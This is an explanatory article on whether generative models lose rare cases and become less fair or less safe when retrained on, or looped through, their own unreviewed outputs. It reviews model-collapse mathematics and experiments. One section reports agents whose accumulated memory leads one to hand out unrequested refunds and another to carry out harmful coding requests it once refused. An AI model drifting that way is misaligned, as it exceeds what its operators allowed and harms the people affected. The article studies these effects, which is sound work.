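# Do generative models become less representative or less ethical when they run on their own unreviewed outputs?

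## What does it mean to leave a generative model to its own outputs?

A generative model produces new text, images or other data resembling the data it was trained on. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and image generators such as Midjourney run on these models. Early generative models learned almost entirely from things people had made, such as books, web pages and captioned photographs. A growing share of what models learn from or respond to now comes from other models, and often nobody has reviewed it. Researchers call this material synthetic data because a model produced it, whereas other data is recorded from people or the world.

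Small faults in a generative model could grow each time it runs on its own outputs. If most nurses in a model's pictures are women, nearly all of them might be after a few rounds. The model might also gradually refuse fewer dangerous requests. Whether these changes happen depends on how the outputs return to the model, and people's ability to detect them depends on what they compare the outputs with.

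### How a model learns and how it produces an output

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, describes how developers build a model in stages. The model is a neural network, made up of layers of simple calculating units. The strength of each connection between units is a number called a weight. In pre-training, developers feed the network billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the network makes a mistake. For a language model, a mistake usually means a poor guess at the next token, which is a word or part of one. In post-training, developers adjust the weights further, for example by rewarding answers that people prefer. Synthetic data is common at this stage because it saves human labour. The weights normally stay fixed once people start using the model.

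To write a sentence, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, draws one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and starts again. That is why the same question can get different answers. A setting called sampling temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the likeliest tokens. If token $i$ has probability $p_i$ at temperature 1, then at temperature $T$ its probability is

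$$p_i(T) = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

Suppose the next word in a sentence about a nurse can only be "she" (probability 0.9) or "he" (0.1). At temperature 0.5, the probability of "she" rises to 0.81 / (0.81 + 0.01), or about 99%. At temperature 2, it falls to 75%. Lowering the temperature can therefore make nurses more uniformly female even if the model never runs on its own outputs. An experimenter who changes the temperature halfway through a loop can't tell whether the loop or the temperature caused a shift.

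Temperature also changes how varied the wording is. The simplest diversity score divides the number of distinct words by the total number of words. For example, "the nurse cares for the patient and the family" has seven distinct words out of nine, which gives 0.78. This ratio falls as a text gets longer, so Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, used a variant that depends much less on length. They had a small language model continue professional biographies from the opening words. At low temperatures, the biographies were far less varied than human writing. At 0.9 they were about as varied, and at 1.2 they were more varied, but their content had also moved further from what people write. A high diversity score therefore doesn't guarantee quality. It also doesn't measure which people the text describes, since a thousand differently worded biographies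 can all describe female nurses.

### Three ways for outputs to come back

In a retraining loop, developers train a new model on data that includes earlier models' outputs. For example, an online shop might use a model to write its product descriptions, and a developer might later collect those pages, along with much of the rest of the web, to train a new model. One full cycle of output and retraining is called a generation. The old outputs affect the new model's weights, so their influence persists even if somebody deletes the pages. Most research on model collapse concerns loops like this one. In model collapse, models progressively lose the original data distribution, starting with rare cases.

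A model can be fed its own outputs without being retrained, in which case its weights don't change. For example, someone might ask a chatbot to summarise a long report, then paste in the summary and ask for a shorter one, and so on. The later summaries can't recover what the first one left out, even though the model is the same at every step. Dogan, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Associational Biases in Inter-Model Communication of Large Generative Models*, built a similar cycle from two models. One draws a picture from a prompt such as "a person feeling happy", the other describes the picture in at most 50 to 60 words, and the description becomes the next prompt. Over repeated cycles, the people in the pictures tended to get younger.

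An agent with a memory can form a loop too. AI agents pursue a goal over many steps using tools such as a web browser, and some keep notes on how earlier tasks went. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) describe a customer-service agent whose notes link refunds with happy customers. It begins to offer refunds to people who never asked for one. Its behavior changes without any change to its weights, because it reads the notes before each new task.

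Shao and colleagues study self-evolving agents more broadly, meaning agents that update their own weights, memory, tools or procedures from experience. An agent that updates its own weights is running a retraining loop, so a product called an "agent" may or may not involve retraining. If the weights are fixed, an operator can restore the original behaviour by wiping the conversation or the memory, but after retraining the operator needs a saved copy of the old weights.

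Few of these loops are fully closed. In the main experiment by Proskurina and colleagues, each synthetic biography opened with 30 tokens of human writing, and the model produced only about 52% of the text on average. People can also intervene at several points, such as when choosing prompts or discarding bad results. Outputs are "unreviewed" here if they are not inspected by anyone who can change what enters the next turn.

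### Representative of what?

An image generator trained on a wide range of animals could produce nothing but new pictures of cats, and every picture would be a valid picture of an animal. Peale, Raman and Reingold (2025), in *Representative Language Generation*, use this case to show why correct outputs are not enough. Their definition adds a condition on groups. For every group $A$ that matters, the chance that an output belongs to $A$ must be close to the share of $A$ in the training data:

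$$P_{\text{out}}(A) \approx \frac{n_A}{n}$$

The left side is the probability that a new output belongs to $A$. The right side is the fraction of the $n$ distinct training examples that belong to $A$, where $n_A$ is the number that do. If a third of the training pictures show cats, a third dogs and a third rabbits, the outputs should split roughly the same way. The groups can also be political views or writing styles.

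The training data is only one possible reference for judging whether outputs are representative. Peale and colleagues themselves suggest feeding the model a "gold-standard" collection assembled to reflect a chosen balance of values and opinions. It is therefore safer to define representativeness as how closely the mix of groups, views or styles in the outputs matches a stated reference, and to avoid the term when nobody has stated one.

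A model that draws nurses as women 90% of the time closely matches the biographies on which Proskurina and colleagues tested their models, where about 91% of the nurses are women. Its figure is slightly too high for registered nurses in the United States, 87.3% of whom were women in 2025 according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, but about right for American nurse practitioners, who have more advanced training and are 90.5% women. Worldwide, women make up 85% of nurses, according to the World Health Organization's news release *Nursing workforce grows, but inequities threaten global health goals* (2025). Someone who wants the pictures to teach children that anyone can be a nurse may want an even split, which the model misses by 40 points.

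Whether a loop makes a model more or less representative can depend on the choice of reference. Suppose the share of women among the nurses it generates falls from 90% to 85% over several turns. The error grows from about 1 point to about 6 if the reference is the biographies, but shrinks from about 5 points to zero if the reference is the world's nurses.

The measure in this example is the group share, the percentage of outputs that show a given group. It is easy to compute, but readers can draw too much from it. If a model's true rate is 90%, a batch of 100 pictures will typically contain between 84 and 96 women, so 100 pictures cannot distinguish 90% from the American 87.3%, though 1,000 probably can. An overall share can also miss differences between roles. A model that draws every nurse as a woman and every surgeon as a man, in equal numbers, still produces as many women as men. Dogan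 and colleagues call the habit of tying a role or an emotion to one group associational bias, and researchers can detect it only by counting within each role. A person in a generated image has no identity beyond an appearance, so Dogan and colleagues count "female-presenting" figures, and any mistakes in judging appearance affect the count.

### What could drift in a model's ethics

Ethical drift is a change in how a model acts on ethical standards over iterations. The term covers at least three things, and a model can get worse at one while staying the same on the others.

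Refusing harmful requests is the easiest behavior to count. Researchers give the model a fixed list of harmful requests and record the percentage it declines, called the refusal rate. Shao and colleagues did this with a coding agent before and after it had built up a memory of strategies from earlier tasks, and the rate fell from 99.4% to 54.4%. That drop overstates the increase in harm. The share of requests in which the agent carried out the harmful task rose from 0.6% to 20.6%, and afterward it neither refused nor carried out about a quarter of them. A high refusal rate can also mislead, because a model that refuses everything, including a harmless question about bleach stains, scores 100%. A drop counts as ethical decline only if the requests on the list are harmful.

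Truthfulness is separate from refusing harmful requests, since a model can refuse every request for a weapon and still invent the sources in a school essay. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists false statements among the persistent failings of current systems. The biography experiment produced many such inventions. Given the opening of a real dietitian's biography, the model added a degree from Brigham Young University where the original has Stony Brook. This was hardly a lie, because the task was only to continue a text, but nothing in the result marks the degree as fictional when a later model trains on it.

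A model should also judge like cases alike. For example, two job applications that differ only in the applicant's name should get the same assessment. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that AI systems sometimes give inconsistent outputs for identical or similar inputs. This becomes a question of fairness when the outputs differ according to characteristics such as sex or race.

Proskurina and colleagues measure gender bias with the equal-opportunity gap. They show the model a biography and ask which of two professions fits, say nurse or physician. For each profession, they take the percentage of men's biographies that the model labels correctly and subtract the percentage for women's. If the model correctly labels 90 of 100 male professors and 70 of 100 female ones, the gap for professors is +20 points. If nurses have a gap of −20, a simple average of the two would be zero,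 even though the model is biased in both professions. So the researchers square the gaps, average the squares and take the square root, which gives 20 for these two professions. A low figure doesn't prove that the model treats people well, because a model that fails men and women equally often also has a gap of zero.

### Telling drift from the bias that was there at the start

To find drift, researchers need to measure a model at least twice with the same test and settings, using the earlier measurement as the baseline. Without a baseline, they cannot tell whether a model that favours men after five generations already favoured them before the first. Shao and colleagues similarly note that much safety testing examines a "static snapshot" of a model and so cannot detect change.

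Studying a retraining loop requires a control as well as a baseline, because any further training changes a model, whether a person or a model wrote the text. The control is a copy of the model that goes through the same amount of training on human data. The biography experiment shows why the control matters. Proskurina and colleagues began with Qwen2.5-0.5B, a publicly available language model that is tiny by current standards, with about half a billion weights. They trained it once on 27,752 human-written biographies. One copy then kept training on those biographies, while another trained on synthetic ones that it regenerated at each turn. They tracked the equal-opportunity gap and the model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects.

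| Stage | Equal-opportunity gap | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 10.32 | 44.38 |
| After one round on human biographies | 13.18 | 42.14 |
| After five rounds, all on human biographies (control) | 12.57 | 34.57 |
| After five rounds, one human and four synthetic | 20.37 | 33.82 |

The first row shows that half of the final 20-point gap existed before any training. Training on the human biographies added nearly three more points. The third row, the control, matters most. Exam scores dropped steeply in the synthetic loop, but they dropped almost as much in the control, so most of the damage to general knowledge seems to come from repeatedly training a small model on short biographies. The gap, however, stayed between about 11 and 13 points in the control and ended slightly below its level after the first round. The rise to 20 therefore does look like an effect of the synthetic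 text, at least for this model and this set of English biographies.

A control trained on human data makes sense only when a model is being trained. For feedback without retraining, the obvious comparison is a batch of fresh outputs from the original prompt. For an agent, it is the same agent with an empty memory, and the refusal rates that Shao and colleagues report use this comparison. A stricter version would fill the memory with an equal amount of human-written notes, because extra text before a request might itself change how often a model refuses.

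## Why do rare cases disappear when a model learns from its own outputs?

In the simplest retraining loop, the first model trains on real data and every later generation trains only on the previous generation's outputs. Developers rarely train models this way, but this loop is the worst case and the easiest to analyse. Rare cases can disappear in two ways. They may be missing from a batch of outputs by chance, or the way the model samples and learns may make them less frequent in every generation. Producing more data in each generation reduces the first kind of loss but not the second.

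### Loss by chance

Suppose a group makes up 1% of the data, each generation produces 100 examples for the next one, and each new model reproduces the shares in its training data exactly. One example misses the group with probability 0.99, so all 100 miss it with probability $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%. Riis (2026), in *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems*, gives the general formula for a word or other form with frequency $p$ and a batch of $M$ examples:

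$$\Pr(\text{missing from the batch}) = (1-p)^M$$

A model trained on no examples of the group gives it a probability of zero, so the group never comes back.

Yet the group's expected share stays at 1%, because the gains and losses cancel exactly on average. The batch has a 37% chance of containing exactly one member, which keeps the share at 1%, and a 26% chance of containing two or more, which raises it. Riis shows that the expected share stays the same in every generation. Geneticists call the same process Wright-Fisher drift. In a small population, a gene variant can spread or die out purely because of which individuals happen to reproduce.

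The group is nevertheless almost certain to die out. If 100 separate loops all start at 1%, the share in each drifts at random until it reaches 0% or 100%. It then stays there, because a model trained on only one kind of example can produce only that kind. The expected average across the loops is still 1%, so once they have all settled, we expect 99 to have lost the group and one to contain nothing else. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) derives the general rule that the probability of eventual loss is 1 minus the starting share. The rule also applies to the majority, which starts at 99% and so has a 1% chance of dying out. Chance alone therefore doesn't raise the majority's expected share, but minorities disappear more often because they start closer to zero.

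How long this takes depends mainly on the number of examples, not the percentage. The results of Suresh and colleagues imply that, in a large dataset, a word that originally occurs $\lambda$ times survives $k$ generations with a probability of about

$$1 - e^{-\lambda g_k}, \qquad g_1 = 1, \quad g_{k+1} = 1 - e^{-g_k}$$

A word that occurs once has an 84% chance of disappearing within ten generations, and a word that occurs five times has a 42% chance. A group that makes up 1% of a dataset of 100,000 has 1,000 examples. Its risk of disappearing is negligible after ten generations and about 14% after 1,000, although it has a 99% chance of disappearing eventually. If a group that size shrinks sharply within five or ten generations, chance is a poor explanation.

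The spread of a numeric trait, such as the ages of people in pictures, narrows for a similar reason. Suppose each model fits a bell curve to the ages in its training data and draws the next batch from that curve. Each time, sampling error multiplies the variance, a standard measure of spread, by a random factor that averages 1. But if the variance grows by half and then falls by half, only 75% of it is left, so in most runs it shrinks over time. Suresh and colleagues find that the spread approaches zero after roughly as many generations as there are examples in each batch.

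### Loss by sharpened sampling

Sampling at a temperature below 1 makes common outputs more common and rare ones rarer. A model trained on those outputs learns the skewed frequencies as if they were the true ones, and sampling from it skews them further.

Take two groups with shares $p$ and $1-p$. The rescaling in the temperature formula cancels out in the ratio of the two shares, so sampling at temperature $T$ simply raises the odds $p/(1-p)$ to the power $1/T$. Each generation therefore multiplies the logarithm of the odds, or log-odds, by $1/T$. After $n$ generations,

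$$\log\frac{p_n}{1-p_n} = \frac{1}{T^n}\,\log\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}$$

At $T = 0.8$, each generation multiplies the log-odds by 1.25. A group that starts at 30% then fares as follows:

| Generation | $T = 0.8$ | $T = 1$ | $T = 1.25$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 25.7% | 30% | 33.7% |
| 3 | 16.0% | 30% | 39.3% |
| 5 | 7.0% | 30% | 43.1% |
| 10 | 0.04% | 30% | 47.7% |

Sharpening does not depend on chance, so the shares would follow this table even if every batch were infinitely large. It consistently favours whichever group is ahead. For example, if 90% of a model's nurses are women, the figure reaches 94% after one generation at $T = 0.8$ and 99.9% after five. High temperatures also distort the shares by pushing every group towards an equal share even when the reference is unequal. Marchi and colleagues (2024) prove in *Heat Death of Generative Models in Closed-Loop Learning*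 that repeated retraining at a fixed temperature other than 1 ends in either a few outputs or a uniform spread, unless enough fresh data enters each round.

Truncated sampling can remove a rare case in a single step. A common version, top-p sampling, keeps only the most likely tokens, adding them in order until their combined probability reaches a threshold. Suppose a model is writing about a nurse and gives "she" a probability of 0.9 and "he" 0.1. A threshold of 0.8 leaves only "she". Every nurse in the next training set is then a woman, so the next model has no examples of male nurses to learn from.

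The temperature calculation assumes that one choice settles which group an output belongs to and that the next model learns the new shares perfectly. In real text, many words together determine whom a passage describes, and learning is imperfect. In *Richness Is Not Evenness*, Srivastava (2026) retrained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019 with 124 million weights, on its own text for nine generations. Srivastava did five runs at each of several temperatures, then measured every final model with the same sampling settings. The table compares those models with generation 0. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text, in this case Jane Austen's *Persuasion*, which was not in the training data. A perplexity of 34 means that the model does about as well as someone guessing among 34 equally likely tokens.

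| Training temperature | Change in number of distinct words | Perplexity on human text, relative to generation 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | −95% | 11.6 times |
| 0.9 | −87% | 7.8 times |
| 1.0 | −43% | 3.8 times |
| 1.1 | +85% | 8.1 times |
| 1.25 | +172% | 45.0 times |

As in the calculation, low temperatures reduce variety and high ones increase it. But with unlimited data, the calculation predicts no change at a temperature of 1, and GPT-2 lost 43% of its distinct words at that temperature. The loss is 24% if we compare only the first 13,000 words of each text, which corrects for the effect of length on vocabulary counts. The model also used words more evenly, as the most common ones became less frequent. For example, "the" fell from 4.9% of all words to 1.8%.

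Vocabulary size alone doesn't show whether a model has recovered or been damaged. At 1.1, the model used 85% more distinct words but predicted human prose far worse. When Srivastava trained GPT-2 on human books instead, the number of distinct words also fell, by about a third, but perplexity improved by 40%.

Truncation did more consistent harm. With a top-p threshold of 0.8 and a temperature of 1, GPT-2 lost 95% of its distinct words. Srivastava repeated the comparison across ten combinations of model, training method and language, including German, Spanish, Hindi and Chinese. The loops with truncation lost between 59% and 92% of their distinct words or characters, while those without it ranged from a 58% loss to a 46% gain. All the models had fewer than a billion weights, so the percentages may not apply to larger models.

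### Errors in the model and its training

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) traces model collapse to three sources of error. One is the chance error of finite samples. The other two, the model's limited capacity and imperfect training, can remove rare cases even when data is unlimited.

A model has too little capacity if no setting of its weights can represent the data. Suppose that 95% of the people in a dataset are 30 years old and 5% are 80, and the model can only fit a single bell curve. The best fit has a mean of 32.5 years and a standard deviation of about 11. Under this curve, only about 5 people in 100,000 are over 75, so the older group nearly disappears in one generation. About a quarter of the people are now between 40 and 60, although the original data had nobody in that range. Shumailov and colleagues point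 out that, without the other two errors, this damage happens only in the first generation, because fitting a bell curve to data that already follows one loses nothing more. More capacity doesn't always help, since a more flexible model may also learn the random quirks of its sample.

Training can go wrong even in a model with ample capacity, because the learning algorithm may not find the best weights, or the objective may reward something slightly different from matching the data. *Temperature, Not Knowledge* (2026) isolates one such error in language models with up to 8 billion weights. If a model trains on exact samples from its own distribution, the expected change to its weights is zero, so retraining need not make it more confident. In these experiments it did, mainly because training went over each self-generated answer twice. Top-p truncation accounted for the rest of the effect.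 Developers who retrain a model on its own outputs could therefore make it more confident without lowering the temperature.

*A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) describes how these errors combine. Each generation moves the model a step away from the previous one. The number of samples determines the size of the random steps, and the training procedure determines whether they tend in one direction. Small steps may take a very long time to eliminate a group if their direction is random, but they add up quickly if they consistently reduce the group's share.

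### The founding experiments

Shumailov and colleagues, whose July 2024 paper in *Nature* brought model collapse to wide attention, distinguish two stages. In early model collapse, a model starts losing information about the rare cases in the tails of the original distribution. In late model collapse, its outputs bear little resemblance to the original data and often vary far less. Average quality scores may barely change during the early stage, because rare cases contribute little to an average.

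Their language experiment used OPT-125m, a model from Meta with about 125 million weights, and a collection of Wikipedia articles called wikitext2. They cut the articles into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model write the next 64 tokens after each block. This produced a synthetic dataset as large as the original, and they trained the next model on it. They continued for nine generations and repeated the experiment five times.

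Training on the real articles lowered the model's perplexity on held-out articles from 115 to 34. Training on generated text made it 20 to 28 points worse. When the researchers kept a random 10% of the real data in every generation, the damage was minor. In one example, given a prompt about medieval church towers, the first model produced a muddled passage about church architecture, and the ninth generation produced a list of jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails.

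A growing share of the generated texts were passages to which the original model would have assigned a very high probability, which fits the loss of rare cases. But the later models also produced more passages that the original model would almost never have produced, so they were making new errors as well as losing rare cases. Repetition was common, so the researchers tried penalising repeated phrases, but this doubled the perplexity.

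This experiment doesn't test loss by pure chance, because the models wrote their text with beam search, which makes no random draws. Beam search tracks several promising continuations at once, five in this case, and outputs the most likely one it finds. This favours common phrasing even more strongly than a low temperature does. The loop also wasn't fully closed, since the prompts in every generation came from the original human text. Shumailov and colleagues argue that losing improbable events matters for fairness because such events often concern marginalised groups, but they did not measure any group's share (the next section covers experiments that did).

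Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD* (short for Model Autophagy Disorder), studied image models and deliberately varied the sampling. One loop began with 70,000 photographs of faces and another with 60,000 handwritten digits. In each generation, they trained a new model from scratch on the same number of synthetic images from the previous model.

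A number $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 controls the sampling. At 1, images are ordinary samples from the model. Lower values keep them closer to the model's most typical outputs, which usually makes individual images look better. For a bell curve, $\lambda$ multiplies the variance at each step, so at $\lambda = 0.7$ the expected variance after five steps is $0.7^5$ times the original, or about 17% of it.

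The researchers measured quality by precision, the fraction of synthetic images that lay close to real ones, and diversity by recall, the fraction of real images that lay close to synthetic ones. With ordinary sampling, both fell over the generations. The faces developed cross-hatched patterns, and the digits were illegible by the tenth generation. With $\lambda$ at 0.7 for faces and 0.5 for digits, precision rose, but recall fell faster than with ordinary sampling.

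Alemohammad and colleagues observed this trade in a model that draws whichever digit a user requests, so no digit could crowd out the others. Under biased sampling, the digits stayed legible but lost variety until the model drew essentially one version of each. A developer who checked only whether the images looked good, or whether every digit was present, would have missed this loss.

### What later work has changed

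Experiments in 2025 and 2026 confirmed that these loops can destroy diversity, but suggested that recursion was not the only cause. In *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse*, Drayson and colleagues (2025) retrained two small language models for nine generations using six ways of choosing words. The methods without random draws, including the five-way beam search used in the 2024 *Nature* language experiment, caused the worst collapse. Sampling at a temperature of 0.9 cut diversity by about 70% in both models, and sampling from the 50 most likely tokens reduced it least. Beam search therefore probably explains much of the severity of the *Nature* result.

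Some dramatic results may come from a software setting. Computers draw "random" numbers from a sequence that depends on a starting value called a seed. Liu and Han (2026) found in *Break Step* that vLLM, a program widely used to run language models, gives every request in a batch the same random draws if the user sets a single seed. Those draws favor the same words in many unrelated texts, and training on the texts makes those words more likely. If the next generation uses the same seed, the draws favor the same words again, by a larger margin.

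When the same random seed was reused throughout, the share of four-word sequences that were unique fell from 98% to 15% in three generations of a model with 1.6 billion weights. The share stayed at about 95% when the seed changed each generation, and above 99% when every request had its own seed. Seed reuse can't explain the *Nature* result, because that study used beam search, which makes no random draws. But Liu and Han found signs of seed reuse in the released data of another peer-reviewed study of model collapse, which used a model with 27 billion weights.

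The loops still did harm with fixed seeds. Five of the eight models Liu and Han tested drifted slowly, as theory predicts when cases are lost by chance. The other three became incoherent within three generations, while their diversity scores stayed high.

Researchers also disagree about what should count as collapse. Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, point out that the same results can count as collapse under one published definition and not under another. A model that forgets rare words but predicts ordinary text well might meet a definition based on the loss of rare cases, but not one that requires a severe drop in overall performance. They recommend reporting the different ways a model has worsened.

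For a social group, such a profile needs to include more than the group's share. Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026), in *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, ran training loops on small pictures of clothing and accessories, with bags as the rare category. Each training set mixed real pictures with synthetic ones, some of which the researchers had deliberately distorted. After six rounds, an image classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the outputs as bags, but the most typical bags had fallen to 57% of their original share. Distortion had pushed pictures of other items across the classifier's boundary, so they counted as bags, while real-looking bags drifted away from the centre of their category. These changes partly cancelled out in the overall share of bags.

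## Does retraining on unreviewed outputs make a model less fair to social groups?

A retraining loop can keep every social group in its outputs and still make the next model less fair to some of them. For example, even if women lawyers make up the same share of the generated biographies in every generation, a model trained on those biographies may get worse at recognising a woman as a lawyer. Several experiments have found such changes, although others, with different loops, found none. The most informative is Proskurina and colleagues' biography experiment, published in August 2026, because it compares the loop with repeated training on human text.

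### Five rounds of generated biographies

Proskurina and colleagues trained the model for one round on the human-written biographies, about 990 for each of 28 professions, and then for five rounds on synthetic biographies. They tried four versions of the loop, combining two ways of starting each round with two ways of prompting the model.

In the recursive versions, each round continues training the model from the previous round, so changes to the weights accumulate. In the iterative versions, the latest model only writes the next training set, and training starts again from the same saved copy. Bias can then pass from one round to the next only through the generated text.

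With seeded generation, the model continues the opening of a real biography. With few-shot generation, it reads three real biographies from a profession and writes a new one for that profession.

The researchers tested each model on about 19,600 other human-written biographies, always pairing each profession with the same alternative. The equal-opportunity gap rose from 13.18 to 19.38 in the recursive loop with seeded generation. The table lists the gap first, then the score on MMLU, the general knowledge exam.

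| Further rounds | Human text only | Recursive, seeded | Recursive, few-shot | Iterative, seeded | Iterative, few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.18 / 42.14 | 13.18 / 42.14 | 13.18 / 42.14 | 13.18 / 42.14 | 13.18 / 42.14 |
| 1 | 12.57 / 40.31 | 15.84 / 41.97 | 16.36 / 40.55 | 17.51 / 42.16 | 16.39 / 41.49 |
| 2 | 11.31 / 38.19 | 15.37 / 39.54 | 18.82 / 38.80 | 17.40 / 40.26 | 16.44 / 40.68 |
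| 3 | 12.44 / 36.29 | 15.90 / 35.54 | 15.64 / 29.23 | 14.15 / 39.94 | 18.15 / 39.83 |
| 4 | 12.57 / 34.57 | 20.37 / 33.82 | 13.93 / 26.85 | 18.34 / 39.27 | 19.66 / 39.42 |
| 5 | not run | 19.38 / 32.08 | 13.45 / 24.63 | 17.92 / 39.14 | 18.90 / 37.31 |

All 20 gaps in the synthetic loops are larger than any gap in the human-only control. That consistency is better evidence than any single figure, because Proskurina and colleagues report one number per round without error bars, and the gap sometimes moves by more than four points between consecutive rounds. Part of the gap existed before the loop began, since the original model started at 10.32.

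The original model recognised male and female attorneys equally well. After one round of training on human biographies, it was about 20 percentage points more accurate for men, and after five synthetic rounds in the recursive seeded loop, it was 49 points more accurate for them. The only other option was "paralegal", so the final model labelled many women attorneys as paralegals. The pattern was reversed for nurses, where the other option was "physician". The model was 9 points less accurate for male nurses than for female nurses before the synthetic rounds and 43 points less accurate after them.

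Attorneys and nurses account for about two thirds of the increase in the squared gaps. The overall gap for the other 26 professions rose only from 13.0 to 15.6. The gap widened in 20 professions, narrowed in seven and stayed at zero for photographers. Some of these changes are probably noise, because among fashion models the language model favoured women by 21 points in the fourth round and men by 24 points in the fifth.

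Rare groups disappearing by chance can't explain the seeded results. Every round reused the same real openings, many of which reveal the person's gender, so the number of male nurses in the training set should have stayed roughly constant. But the continuations could change. If a model tends to continue a woman attorney's biography with a paralegal's duties, the next model trains on fewer examples that connect women with legal practice. This explanation is plausible, but Proskurina and colleagues did not test it.

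Their other measures of bias gave less consistent results. SoFA measures how much the probability of a stereotyped statement depends on which gendered word it contains. In the recursive seeded loop, the SoFA score rose every round, doubling from 0.509 to 1.020. In the other three loops, it ended between 0.656 and 0.726. Proskurina and colleagues report no SoFA scores for the human-only control, so some of the increase may come from further training of any kind.

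The evidence that synthetic text makes this model less fair rests mainly on the equal-opportunity gap, because two other measures add little support. CrowS-Pairs measures how often the model assigns a higher probability to the stereotyped sentence in a nearly identical pair, with 50% indicating no preference. In the recursive seeded loop, this fell from 57.81% to 55.63%, the same as the original model's score. The difference in how well the model predicts women's and men's biographies grew from 0.093 to 0.106 over four synthetic rounds, but it also reached 0.103 in the control.

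### Does unfairness come before collapse?

Proskurina and colleagues call their result "fairness collapse" and argue that it comes before the usual signs of model collapse. If they are right, a developer who watches only general performance will miss the harm as it grows.

The first round of the recursive seeded loop fits this account. The gap rose 2.7 points to 15.84, while the MMLU score barely moved, from 42.14 to 41.97. But some of the swings between later rounds were at least as large as that rise. The gap first passed 20 in round four, and by then the model had lost more than eight points on MMLU. The control shows that general decline doesn't fully explain the wider gap, but the clearest unfairness in this loop appeared after the decline had begun.

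The iterative loops support the claim better. With few-shot generation, the gap reached 19.66 in round four, when the MMLU score was less than three points below its starting value. The share of biographies that the model labelled correctly rose from 80% to 83%, so anyone tracking only overall accuracy would have thought the model was improving.

Perplexity is much weaker evidence. In the recursive seeded loop it fell from 16.07 to 10.55, which Proskurina and colleagues take as a sign that the model was still getting better at predicting language. But they measured each model on the text it had just trained on, and that text changed every round. The score may have fallen only because the synthetic biographies were becoming more predictable, as they would in a collapsing loop. Perplexity fell to 12.01 even in the control, where the model kept training on the same human biographies. A fair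 test would use human writing that the model had never trained on.

In the recursive loop with few-shot generation, the gap between men and women rose to 18.82, then returned to 13.45 by the fifth round, almost the same as before the loop began. Much of this narrowing probably came from the model's general decline rather than from fairer treatment. Its MMLU score fell to 24.63 over the same period, about what guessing among four answers would give. A model that gets worse at telling professions apart is also less able to tell them apart differently for men and women, though this one had not lost the ability completely and still chose the right profession 72% of the time.

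So unfairness can grow without a drop in general scores, but the gap is not a dependable early warning, since it may shrink again as the model deteriorates. The experiment covers only one small model, English biographies and two genders. Proskurina and colleagues caution that results may differ for much larger models and for loops in which somebody filters the synthetic text.

### Earlier experiments with images

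The idea that these loops harm particular groups predates the biography experiment. In *Fairness Feedback Loops*, Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot (2024) studied chains of models in which a generator produces images and a classifier labels them. In each generation, a new generator trains on the previous generator's images. A new classifier then trains on the new generator's images, using labels from the previous classifier. Errors can therefore build up in both the images and the labels.

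Their best-known result uses CelebA, a collection of about 200,000 photographs of celebrities. The classifier predicted whether somebody had rated the person in each photograph "attractive", and the researchers compared its results for men and women. Its accuracy fell by 15%, and the minority group disappeared from the generated images.

Men were the minority, making up about 42% of the photographs. Wyllie and colleagues designated women as the favoured group after seeing that the loop converged on them. The experiment shows that a large group can vanish, but not that loops particularly affect groups that already face discrimination. The loop also doesn't always converge on the larger category. Slightly more than half of the original photographs are labelled "attractive", yet the loop converged on faces that the labelling model classified as unattractive.

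The models' low quality also limits the result. The classifiers began at roughly 60% accuracy on a task where guessing gives about 50%, and within one to five generations the images were useless for training a classifier. The researchers counted men and women with another classifier, trained on real photographs. It was 98% accurate on real faces, but that is weak evidence of its accuracy on badly degraded ones.

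In loops run on simpler images, which category came to dominate depended partly on what a blurred average of the data happened to resemble. Wyllie and colleagues coloured handwritten digits red or green to create two artificial groups, and used a classifier to separate the digits 0–4 from 5–9. After enough generations, every image looked like an 8, or like all the digits laid on top of one another. An 8 belongs to the higher class, so that class took over, while the two colours stayed fairly balanced. A similar loop on photographs of house numbers drifted towards a 3, and a single combination of colour and class filled 60% of the training batches.

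Retraining gave a third result on FairFace, a set of about 108,500 faces chosen to balance race and gender. The loop kept the groups in proportion even as the pictures deteriorated badly. But the first generator had already produced too few faces from six of the seven racial groups. Some of the damage therefore came before any model had trained on synthetic images, and a loop that preserves its starting shares will preserve that kind of error too.

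Wyllie and colleagues also show how a developer could miss this decline. When they graded each classifier against its predecessor's labels, accuracy stayed near 100% and one of their main measures of unfairness stayed near zero. Each model had learned its predecessor's mistakes, and the test counted those mistakes as correct answers. The decline appeared only when they graded the classifiers against the original human-labelled data.

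The simulations also included a feedback loop through users. If a service works badly for a group, its members may stop using it, and the next training set will contain less of their data. Even newly collected human data could then become less representative. In simulations with the coloured digits, adding real data slowed model collapse but still allowed this loss of representation. Corrective sampling reduced some of the harm. All these chains of models are a deliberate worst case, because each generation's synthetic data comes only from the immediately preceding models.

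### Why might the majority gain in a single step?

Image generators can amplify bias even without being retrained on their own outputs. In *Deeper Diffusion Models Amplify Bias* (2025), Hakemi, Hassan and colleagues trained image generators once on the same celebrity photographs, 58.32% of which show women. Deeper models, which process an image through more successive stages, produced a higher share of women than shallow ones. The largest increase over the training data was 12.82 percentage points, to about 71% women.

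Hakemi and colleagues explain this by comparing the generator to a method that classifies a new example by its nearest neighbours. A deeper model encodes images more abstractly, which blurs the differences between neighbouring training examples. If one output represents several merged examples, it will tend to belong to the group most common among them.

A vote among three neighbours illustrates the effect. If a group makes up a share $p$ of the data and each neighbour is an independent draw, the probability that the group has a majority of the three is

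$$p' = p^3 + 3p^2(1-p)$$

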